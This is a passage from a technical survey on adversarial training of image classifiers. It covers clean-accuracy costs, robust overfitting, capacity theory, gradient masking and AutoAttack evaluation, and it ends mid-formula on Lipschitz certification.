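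The best evidence that scale can nearly remove the loss of clean accuracy comes from models trained on images and captions from the web. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a version of CLIP, which matches images to text, on more than five billion samples. Without training on ImageNet's labels, the model reached 74.8% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. Two ordinary CLIP models scored 76.6% and 72.8% on clean images. But the robust model was larger and used different data, so we can't tell from these figures how well an ordinary model with the same resources would have done. The robust model also did much worse than the ordinary ones on satellite images, scoring 37.8% compared with about 62%.

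A comparison within the same project keeps more factors constant. Wang and colleagues used the robust CLIP model as the visual part of a system that answers questions about images, then trained the whole system with and without attacks. Even after billions of training samples, clean accuracy on the VQAv2 question set fell as the attack budget grew, from 74.8% without further adversarial training to 73.8% with a budget of 4/255 and 69.5% with 8/255.

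### Adversarial perturbations that improve clean accuracy

Some researchers use adversarial perturbations only to improve clean accuracy. Takeru Miyato and colleagues developed virtual adversarial training for problems with few labels. Its penalty has the same general form as the one in TRADES, but they used it to learn from unlabelled data, assuming that nearby inputs usually belong to the same class.

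The assumption is less helpful with larger perturbations. Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust consistency training, an extension of this idea that penalizes changes in prediction on unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 83.2% clean accuracy, slightly below TRADES without the extra images. Robust self-training with TRADES, which also fits labels that an ordinary network assigns to the same images, reached 89.7%.

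For large image classifiers, the best-known method is AdvProp, introduced by Cihang Xie and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020). They suspected that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy partly because clean and attacked images have different statistics inside the network. Batch normalization rescales a network's internal signals using averages over each batch, and mixing the two kinds of image distorts those averages. AdvProp normalizes the two kinds separately while sharing the other weights, and it uses only the normalization for clean images at test time. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 by 0.7 points, and a larger network, EfficientNet-B8, reached 85.5% without extra training data.

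Text models need a different kind of perturbation, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. FreeLB, from Chen Zhu and colleagues, perturbs the vectors that represent words inside the model. It raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the stronger RoBERTa-large. The smaller gain for RoBERTa-large would make sense if the perturbations make up for limited data, although a higher starting score also leaves less room for improvement. A perturbed vector usually corresponds to no actual word, so FreeLB doesn't train against an attack that someone could carry out by editing text.

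Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, also perturb signals inside the network, reusing gradients from the previous batch to save computation. In a small network trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, their method raised clean accuracy from 39.5% to 43.3%, while single-step attacks on the input raised it to 40.5%. Training on input attacks reduced the network's sensitivity in every direction. The layerwise method mainly reduced it in directions where the network was already least sensitive, which preserved more of the variation that helps distinguish classes.

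In all these methods, the trainer can choose the size and weight of the perturbations based on their effect on clean accuracy. In the two-feature example, such a trainer would pick a size or weight below 0.1, and the goal of learning would stay the same. Someone who trains for robustness at 8/255 can't make these choices based on clean accuracy.

A network trained for robustness can nearly match the clean accuracy of an ordinary one. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains a single network on a mixture of clean images and attacks of several sizes. Increasing the share of clean images on CIFAR-10 raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 92.1% to 92.8%, close to the 93.0% that Bunzel lists for an ordinary network of this type. Accuracy against attacks of size 8/255 also rose, from 43.5% to 44.9%. For a larger WideResNet, the same change raised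 clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6%, still below the 96.0% of an ordinary WideResNet, and lowered robust accuracy from 48.3% to 46.6%.

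## Whether adversarial training limits a network's capacity

Besides changing the goal of learning, adversarial training might limit a network's capacity, which is the range of functions that training can fit. If it does, it should make random labels hard to fit and narrow the gap between training and test performance.

### Fitting random labels

Ordinary deep networks can fit a training set with random labels. The labels follow no pattern, so the network has to memorize the label of every image. Dong and colleagues repeated this test with adversarial training, where the network must also give the memorized label for every perturbed version of the image within the perturbation budget. They trained a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD attacks with ε = 8/255. They used no data augmentation, weight decay or dropout.

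With the true labels, PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% accuracy on the training set, with and without an attack. With random labels, PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES still reached 99.8% clean and 99.6% robust training accuracy. Its clean test accuracy was 9.8%, about chance for ten classes, so the network had only memorized the training images.

Dong and colleagues saw the same contrast on two other datasets, with two other architectures and under ℓ2 attacks, although TRADES fell short of 100% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On CIFAR-10, TRADES could fit random labels even at 16/255. At 32/255, neither method came close to 100% robust training accuracy, even with the correct labels.

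Explicit regularizers affected memorization more than Dong and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the effect isn't significant. Data augmentation and weight decay together lowered TRADES's robust training accuracy on random labels to 69.6%, although clean training accuracy stayed above 99%.

### Why PGD training fails on random labels

On the same architecture where PGD training failed, TRADES found weights that resist PGD attacks on nearly all the randomly labelled images. The architecture therefore has enough capacity, but PGD training doesn't find suitable weights. Larger networks, single-step attacks, other optimizers and other learning rates didn't help. PGD training converged with a budget of 1/255, but not with 2/255 or more.

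Dong and colleagues trace the failure to unstable gradients. Suppose moving an input by a distance ε changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights by at most $K\varepsilon$. The attack picks one point within ε of the image before a weight update and may pick a very different one afterward. Even if the update barely changes the gradient at the clean image, the gradient that PGD training follows can jump by up to $2K\varepsilon$. This is an upper limit, but measurements suggest large jumps do occur. When Dong and colleagues moved the weights of an untrained network slightly in a random direction, the gradient of the PGD objective changed abruptly, while the gradients of the clean loss and the TRADES objective changed more smoothly.

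TRADES seems to avoid the problem because its clean loss dominates early training. During the first 25 epochs on random labels, clean training accuracy began to rise while robust accuracy did not. The network memorized the images first and then extended each answer to the surrounding region. Dong and colleagues gave PGD training a similar start by minimizing

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\gamma\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

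and gradually raising γ from 0 to 1. Training then converged on random labels. At γ = 1 the clean loss has disappeared, and what remains is the min-max objective on which PGD training had failed. If the network had lacked the capacity to fit these labels under attack, a gentler start could not have helped. The obstacle was optimization.

PGD training, as people usually run it, arguably limits what gradient descent can fit, but this limit matters only when most labels are wrong. As Dong and colleagues randomized more of the labels, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily until PGD training stopped converging, which happened by the time 80% of the labels were random. With the true labels, the network could fit almost the whole training set.

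### The clean gap and the robust gap

An adversarially trained network has two generalization gaps. The clean gap is the difference between training and test accuracy on unperturbed images, and the robust gap is the same difference under attack. Dong and colleagues measured both for TRADES on CIFAR-10 with the true labels.

| Added regularizers | Clean: training | Clean: test | Clean gap | Robust: training | Robust: test | Robust gap |
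|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 77.5% | 22.2 | 99.7% | 37.5% | 62.2 |
| Weight decay | 99.6% | 77.3% | 22.3 | 99.5% | 38.9% | 60.6 |
| Dropout | 99.7% | 80.0% | 19.7 | 99.4% | 39.9% | 59.5 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 99.5% | 84.3% | 15.2 | 97.3% | 49.2% | 48.1 |

Ordinary training with augmentation also fits nearly every CIFAR-10 training image and gets about 95% of test images right, so its clean gap is about five points. Measured in accuracy, adversarial training has a wider clean gap than this, and its robust gap is about three times as wide as its clean gap.

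The gap between training and test accuracy under attack depends heavily on the dataset. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network's robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to its training accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network fully fitted its training set under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

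### The case for regularization

Wen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the clean gap because they measure it in loss, not accuracy. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. As the budget grew, clean training loss rose and the gap between training and test loss shrank on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even the test loss tended to fall, although more test images were misclassified. They infer that adversarial training regularizes networks by reducing their capacity to fit training samples.

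The measurements suggest that the networks became less confident. The correct class scored closer to the highest-scoring wrong class, so more test images fell just on the wrong side of a decision boundary, but fewer were misclassified with high confidence. Lower confidence can therefore narrow the gap in loss while widening the gap in errors, as two hypothetical networks illustrate. The confident network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 when it is right and 0.001 when it is wrong. The cautious network gives it 0.7 and 0.2.

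| Network | Training error | Test error | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Cautious | 2% | 20% | 0.38 | 0.61 |

The gap in loss falls from 0.69 to 0.23, while the gap in error rises from 10 points to 18. Wen and colleagues saw this pattern on CIFAR-10, where the error gap widened as the budget grew. They attribute it to the network having enough spare capacity to overfit, and they consider loss the better measure of generalization because it takes confidence into account. When they also capped the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the error gap gradually changed from widening with the budget to narrowing with it.

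Loss is a questionable measure of capacity, however. Dividing all of a network's logits by ten makes it less confident and can shrink the gap in loss without changing any of its answers. Wen and colleagues write that adversarial robustness does not hamper the ability to fit arbitrary labels, which agrees with the random-label experiments. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that adversarial training discourages confident predictions. They also leave out the robust gap, because they wanted to explain the drop in clean accuracy.

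### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, test performance usually keeps improving or levels off as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust test error reaches its lowest point shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then rises, while robust training error keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. Unlike the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training, robust overfitting appears under the same attack that the network trains on. The table gives their results for ℓ∞ attacks, with a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets.

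| Dataset and network | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best checkpoint | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean test error fell slightly while robust test error rose by seven or eight points, so someone who watched only clean accuracy would have seen no reason to stop training.

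The ImageNet result is less clear-cut. Rice and colleagues continued training a released network, and its robust error fell from 66.4% to 62.7% and then rose. The error also fluctuated widely, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs.

Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting at every network width they tried, and wider networks did better. If excess capacity caused robust overfitting, smaller networks should overfit less. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network instead lowered its best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%.

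### Adding regularizers to adversarial training

Rice and colleagues also tested whether standard regularizers prevent robust overfitting. They used a pre-activation ResNet-18, which is smaller than the WRN-28-10, so the baseline is different. Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with nearly the same settings and no added remedy for overfitting, and its robust error rose from a low of 47.4% to 55.1% by the end of training.

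| Added to PGD training | Robust error, best | Robust error, final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (masking part of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |

For early stopping, the final error is that of the checkpoint that did best on the held-out images. Each of the other methods used its best setting, and none ended with a lower error than early stopping. The appendix gives the final error for the ℓ2 penalty as 51.4% instead of 55.2%, but both are well above the 46.9% for early stopping.

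Very strong weight penalties removed the gap between training and test performance, but robust test error was worse because the network fitted both sets poorly. Limiting capacity usually has this effect, but PGD training alone does not.

### Hard examples

Dong and colleagues suggest that the labels partly cause robust overfitting. Standard adversarial training pushes the network to give the correct class a probability of 1 throughout the allowed region. When an image lies near the boundary between two classes, the network can sometimes do this only by memorizing the image. Consistent with this explanation, robust overfitting didn't occur at small perturbation budgets. Largely the same training images were also hard for two networks trained from different random starts, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

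Their remedy penalizes the squared difference between the network's prediction on an attacked image and a running average of its past predictions for that image. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.7% to 50.6% and the final accuracy from 41.8% to 49.6%.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tracked accuracy separately on the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images. After the learning rate fell at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the hard images began to rise just as robust test accuracy began to drop. Accuracy on the easy images hardly changed. Removing the hard images at that point improved test accuracy in ordinary training, and improved it more in adversarial training. Lee and colleagues propose keeping these images but softening their labels in proportion to their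 difficulty. If they are right, an adversarially trained network still has enough capacity to memorize its hardest examples, and memorizing them lowers its test accuracy.

### Why robust learning can need more data

A large robust gap could also mean that the training set is too small for the task. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this can happen with a simple data distribution. Each label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each input is $y\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of $d$ coordinates. The vector θ has length $\sqrt d$, and σ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. A single training example $(x,y)$ is then enough for the linear classifier with weights $w=yx$ to have a clean error of at most 1%.

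For example, let $d=10{,}000$ and σ = 4, with every coordinate of θ equal to 1 or −1. The one-example classifier has an average margin of about 10,000 on new inputs, with a standard deviation of about 1,650, so it is almost always right. But its weights are mostly noise, and their average absolute value is 3.3. An ℓ∞ attack that can change each coordinate by up to 0.5 lowers the margin by about 0.5 × 33,000 = 16,500, making nearly every prediction wrong. Averaging $yx$ over ten examples cancels much of the noise and reduces the weights' average absolute value to 1.3. The same attack then lowers the margin by only about 6,500, and the classifier is still almost always right.

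Noise in the weights lets the attacker lower the margin, which is about $d$, by roughly $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$. The number of examples $n$ must therefore grow like $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ when $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better, whatever type of model it uses. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error is close to one half.

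More expressive models can sometimes generalize robustly from less data. In a second distribution, every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1 and agrees only slightly more often than not with a pattern for its class. Robust linear classifiers need a number of examples that grows almost in proportion to the number of coordinates, $d$. But a classifier that first replaces each coordinate with its sign needs no more data than clean learning does, because an attacker with a budget below 1 can't change any sign. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and adding a similar threshold greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST.

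### Extra and generated data

If robust overfitting comes from having too little data, more images should reduce it. Rice and colleagues tried robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images. The best robust error of their ResNet-18 fell from 46.7% to 40.2%, a larger improvement than any other method gave. The smoothed error curve was fairly flat, although the final error averaged 47.1%, which seems to indicate severe overfitting. Robust error fluctuated over a range of almost ten points from epoch to epoch, so choosing a good checkpoint still mattered.

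Later training sets have been much larger and relied more on generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on 500 million mostly generated samples, and it reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best checkpoint of Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained only on the original images, reached 47.7%. The networks also differed in size and training method, so data explains only part of the improvement. Test accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the robust gap has closed, or whether robustness still peaks before training ends. But memorizing hundreds of millions of samples is much harder than memorizing 50,000, so robust overfitting should be weaker at this scale.

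### Measuring capacity under attack

Rademacher complexity is learning theory's formal version of the random-label test. Each training example gets a random sign, and the complexity of a class of functions is the highest correlation between those signs and the outputs of any function in the class, averaged over all choices of signs. A low value guarantees that training and test loss stay close for every function in the class.

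Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, compare this measure with and without an attack. Take all linear classifiers whose weights satisfy $\|w\|_p\le W$, and let $\mathfrak R$ be the complexity of their clean outputs and $\mathfrak R_{\rm adv}$ that of their margins under the worst ℓ∞ attack. Then

$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak R,\;c\,\varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}\;\le\;\mathfrak R_{\rm adv}\;\le\;\mathfrak R+\varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

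where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. An attack therefore never lowers the complexity of the class. With a cap on the ℓ2 norm, the extra term grows with $\sqrt d$. With a cap on the ℓ1 norm it doesn't depend on $d$, so an ℓ1 penalty may help adversarial training generalize, and it did so in experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to attacks measured in any ℓp norm.

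The extra term is often small for images, because their clean complexity also grows with $\sqrt d$. If pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 and the weights have a bounded ℓ2 norm, a budget of 8/255 raises the complexity by at most about 9%, regardless of image size. So the theorem rules out a reduction in complexity for linear classifiers but doesn't explain a robust gap as large as the one on CIFAR-10.

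Yin and colleagues prove that, for neural networks whose layers' spectral norms have a product of at most $r$, the complexity under attack is at least a constant times $r\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$. Adversarial training could offset this by reducing the product, but Bietti and colleagues found that the product rose as PGD training became stronger.

Such norms also predict the robust gap poorly. Dong and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks using the product of spectral norms, the ℓ1 norm of the weights and the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. By these measures, networks trained on random labels could look simpler than networks trained on true labels, even though the latter generalized far better. The flatness of the loss with respect to the weights predicted the gap more reliably.

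### The law of robustness

Another line of theory asks how many parameters a network needs to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider $n$ training examples with $d$-dimensional inputs and noisy targets. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is the lowest expected squared error that any predictor can achieve on new data. If a model with $p$ parameters has a training error of $\sigma^2-\tau$, it has fitted some of the noise. They prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

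$$\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

The main condition is isoperimetry, which means that in high dimensions a function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on almost all inputs. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this condition.

The proof idea is easiest to follow with random ±1 labels. Fix a function with Lipschitz constant $L$. It can't be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share, so for at least one of the two labels, the probability that it is near that label on a random input is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that it fits all $n$ examples is then at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Fitting $n$ points with a bounded Lipschitz constant therefore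 takes about $nd$ parameters, compared with about $n$ without that constraint.

A limit on the Lipschitz constant therefore restricts capacity if the network has too few parameters. Adversarial training doesn't impose this limit directly, since it constrains the network only near the training inputs, but it works poorly on small networks. Bubeck and Sellke point to published MNIST experiments in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% once networks had around 200,000 parameters. Their formula suggests that between one and ten million parameters are needed, if MNIST images effectively have between 15 and 150 dimensions instead of 784. They call this comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured robust test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, which the theorem doesn't cover. They also note that stopping training before the model fits the noise can avoid the need for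 a large network.

The factor of $d$ depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for arbitrary data distributions, so about $n$ parameters may be enough to fit some data smoothly.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to the robust gap. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, offer a partial answer for squared error. If a function has Lipschitz constant $L$, an attack of ℓ2 size ρ changes its output by at most $L\rho$. Its robust training error is therefore at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho)^2$, where $\hat R$ is its clean training error, while its robust test error is at least $\sigma^2$. This gives

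$$\text{robust gap}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho\big)^2 .$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\hat R=0.04$ and $L\rho=0.1$, the robust training error is at most 0.09, so the robust gap is at least 0.16. A smooth function that has fitted noise must therefore have a robust gap.

More and colleagues use this inequality to derive lower bounds on $L$. Across all Lipschitz functions, the bound has the same order as an earlier one, $n^{1/d}$, which is almost constant for images. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004. For functions with low robust loss, the bound also depends on the size of the attack. Neither bound involves the number of parameters, and the paper reports no experiments.

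The inequality also can't explain why the robust gap is so much wider than the clean gap. In the example, the clean gap is at least $0.25-0.04=0.21$, which is more than the 0.16 guaranteed under attack. The guaranteed robust gap comes entirely from clean overfitting and can't exceed $\sigma^2-\hat R$, but the robust gap measured on CIFAR-10 is about three times the clean gap.

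## Choosing defenses and interpreting robustness gains

Someone choosing a defense needs to know whether a penalty that takes less compute can replace attacks during training, whether using both works better than either alone, and which perturbations the trained network will withstand. Each sense of "regularization" implies an answer that researchers can test by training networks.

| If adversarial training acts as | then | Results on deep networks |
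|---|---|---|
| a penalty on the weights | weight decay or a limit on layer norms can replace it at any ε | Limits on layer norms alone gave little robustness on CIFAR-10 |
| a penalty on the gradient at each training input | a gradient penalty can replace it at small ε, and the gap grows with ε | Roughly confirmed on ImageNet |
| a new goal, set by the chosen attack | protection carries over to other norms only in part | Protection across norms is limited |
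| a limit on capacity | remedies for overfitting add little to it | Early stopping and extra data add a lot |

Geometry explains much of the result for other norms. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an attacker who changes each by 8/255 moves the image by $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$ in the ℓ2 norm. But an ℓ2 attacker can change a single pixel value by the whole budget, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit if the budget is above 8/255, or about 0.031. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lies between these two figures, so robustness to ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 does not guarantee robustness to ℓ2 attacks at 0.5, or vice versa.

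The gradient-penalty view suggests that ℓ∞ training gives better protection against ℓ2 attacks, but only for some networks. To first order, an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ and an ℓ2 attack of size $r$ raises it by $r\|g\|_2$. If all the derivatives in $g$ have the same size, the increases are equal at $r=1.74$, so protection carries over well. If one derivative dominates, they are equal at $r=0.031$. Training on ℓ∞ attacks makes gradients sparser, which moves a network toward the second case. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited robustness under other distance measures.

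### Gradient masking

Equating robustness with a small gradient can also mislead someone testing a defense. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it can fail to find adversarial examples when a network's gradients are tiny or erratic, even if the decision boundary is as close to the data as before. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Making a network more confident can by itself cause gradient masking. Suppose the correct logit in a two-class network exceeds the wrong one by 10. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.00005, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to that probability. Multiplying all logits by 20 changes none of the network's answers, but the probability of the wrong class falls to about $10^{-87}$, which standard single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. A penalty on the loss gradient would also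 be zero, even though the nearest adversarial example hasn't moved.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defense. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective.

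Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some of these defenses included steps that have no useful derivative, some added randomness, and some ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded. They built an attack for each cause. For example, when a step had no useful derivative, they ran the real defense in the forward pass and a smooth substitute in the backward pass. For random defenses, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Six of the seven defenses fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh fell to 55%. They found no sign of masking in PGD-based adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

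They also list five warning signs:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks with access.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.
- Even an unlimited budget leaves some accuracy.

### What AutoAttack adds

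Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers could test defenses without tuning an attack for each one. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε, halve the step when progress stalls, and resume from the best point found so far. One of them maximizes cross-entropy. The other uses a targeted version of the loss

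$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by 20 leaves this ratio unchanged, so overconfidence can't hide the gradient. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes randomly chosen squares of the image and needs only the network's outputs. It can therefore expose a network that defeats the other three by masking its gradients.

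Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test. Accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it further.

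A recent penalty-based defense shows why the choice of attack matters. *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) penalizes the angle between a layer's features and the gradient of the loss with respect to them. If the two align perfectly at the input, perturbations perpendicular to the image don't change the loss to first order. On CIFAR-10, the defended network kept 74.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 24.6% for an adversarially trained one. Under the targeted version of AutoAttack's PGD, it kept 19.4%, compared with 28.0% for the adversarially trained network. The paper also lists about 86% accuracy under AutoAttack for the undefended network, which had 0.0% under that targeted attack. Since AutoAttack includes an attack of this kind, the 86% probably reflects an error in the test.

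### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, attribute another apparent gain to an "implicit regularizer". They trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning. The network samples a label, half the time from its own predicted probabilities and half the time uniformly, and gets a reward of 1 if the label is right. On CIFAR-10, this raised a small convolutional network's accuracy under PGD from 5.0% to 55.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 88.5%. They also combined both this method and ordinary training with TRADES.

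| Training | PGD, ℓ2, ε = 7 | PGD, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | Transferred attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0% | 13.4% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 15.8% | 8.3% | 12.0% |
| Ordinary + TRADES | 5.0% | 25.1% | 9.5% | 19.6% |
| Reinforcement learning + TRADES | 48.6% | 38.5% | 30.9% | 32.4% |

Perturbations computed on the ordinary network and transferred to the network trained by reinforcement learning fool it far more often than a PGD attack run directly on it, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking. There is also almost no difference between the two kinds of training under Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

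The ℓ2 results are inconsistent with the ℓ∞ results too. An attacker who changes every pixel value by up to 16/255 changes the image by at most 3.48 in the ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 3.5 can make all the same changes. The network trained by reinforcement learning had 4.2% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack at 16/255, so its true accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 can't be higher than 4.2%. Yet it had 65.5% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, which means that attack missed adversarial examples for more than 60% of the test images. ℓ2 PGD was too weak even against the ordinary network, which had 14.3% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD at 3.5 but only 0.3% under the ℓ∞ attack.

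Zou and colleagues also found that the gradients were on average only about 10% smaller after reinforcement learning. In the Swin-B networks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured on ImageNet, they were roughly a hundred times smaller after adversarial training. Reinforcement learning changed the direction of the gradients more than their size. During PGD on the ordinary network, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. After reinforcement learning, the similarity was close to zero or negative, so the steps partly cancelled out. This explains why PGD failed, but it isn't evidence that the decision boundary moved away from the data.

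Zou and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning alone leaves the adversarial examples in place, and they recommend combining it with adversarial training. The evidence for this is better, because the combination also does well under Square Attack and transferred attacks. But their reinforcement learning runs lasted 2,000 epochs and their ordinary runs 100, so we can't tell whether the combination's advantage comes from reinforcement learning or from much more adversarial training. The advantage also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training with TRADES did slightly better under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, with 19.0% against 18.0%.

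### How to attribute a gain

Before crediting a robustness gain to a penalty or any other change in training, researchers have to rule out simpler explanations. The following steps address the most common ones.

1. **Match clean accuracy.** Most defenses can trade clean accuracy for robustness. Train each method at several strengths and compare networks with the same clean accuracy, as Roth and colleagues did for their Jacobian penalty.

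2. **Tune the penalty and ε separately.** Suppose PGD training at 8/255 gives 82% clean and 50% robust accuracy, and adding a penalty changes these to 80% and 51%. If PGD training at 9/255 without the penalty also gives 80% and 51%, the penalty has only done the work of a larger budget. Showing that two methods add up takes a search over both settings, including zero for each.

3. **Use an early-stopped baseline.** Researchers widely saw TRADES as a large advance over PGD training, with a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues found that PGD training reached 43.2% if they also picked its best checkpoint. In their own run of TRADES, the error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end. Comparing the best checkpoint of one method with the last checkpoint of another can thus create a difference of seven or eight points. A held-out set is the right place to pick checkpoints,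 because picking them on the test set makes every method look slightly better than it is.

4. **Match data and compute.** Extra images can improve robustness more than a change of objective. Compute is harder to match because methods differ in the cost of each update. Counting forward and backward passes, a gradient penalty needs five per batch and three-step PGD training needs eight, so equal compute would allow the penalty 60% more updates.

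5. **Report several budgets and a strong attack.** Results at small budgets show whether a first-order penalty works where theory says it should, and results at large budgets show how quickly it fails. Accuracy should approach zero as the budget grows. Attacks in a second norm can reveal contradictions like the one in the reinforcement learning results.

The ImageNet comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues meets most of these conditions, although PGD training used a single value of ε and more compute than the penalty. It supports using a gradient penalty as a reasonable substitute for adversarial training when training time is limited, the network has smooth activations, and the perturbation budget is at most about 4/255. For ReLU networks or larger budgets, the evidence favours adversarial training.

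### Networks that come with a guarantee

Adversarial training provides no guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried. Networks with a known Lipschitz constant do, and Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to get one from a single forward pass. Let $F_j(x)$ be the network's score for class $j$, let $y$ be the class with the highest score, and let $L$ be an upper bound on the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the vector of scores. No perturbation of ℓ2 size up to

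$$\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

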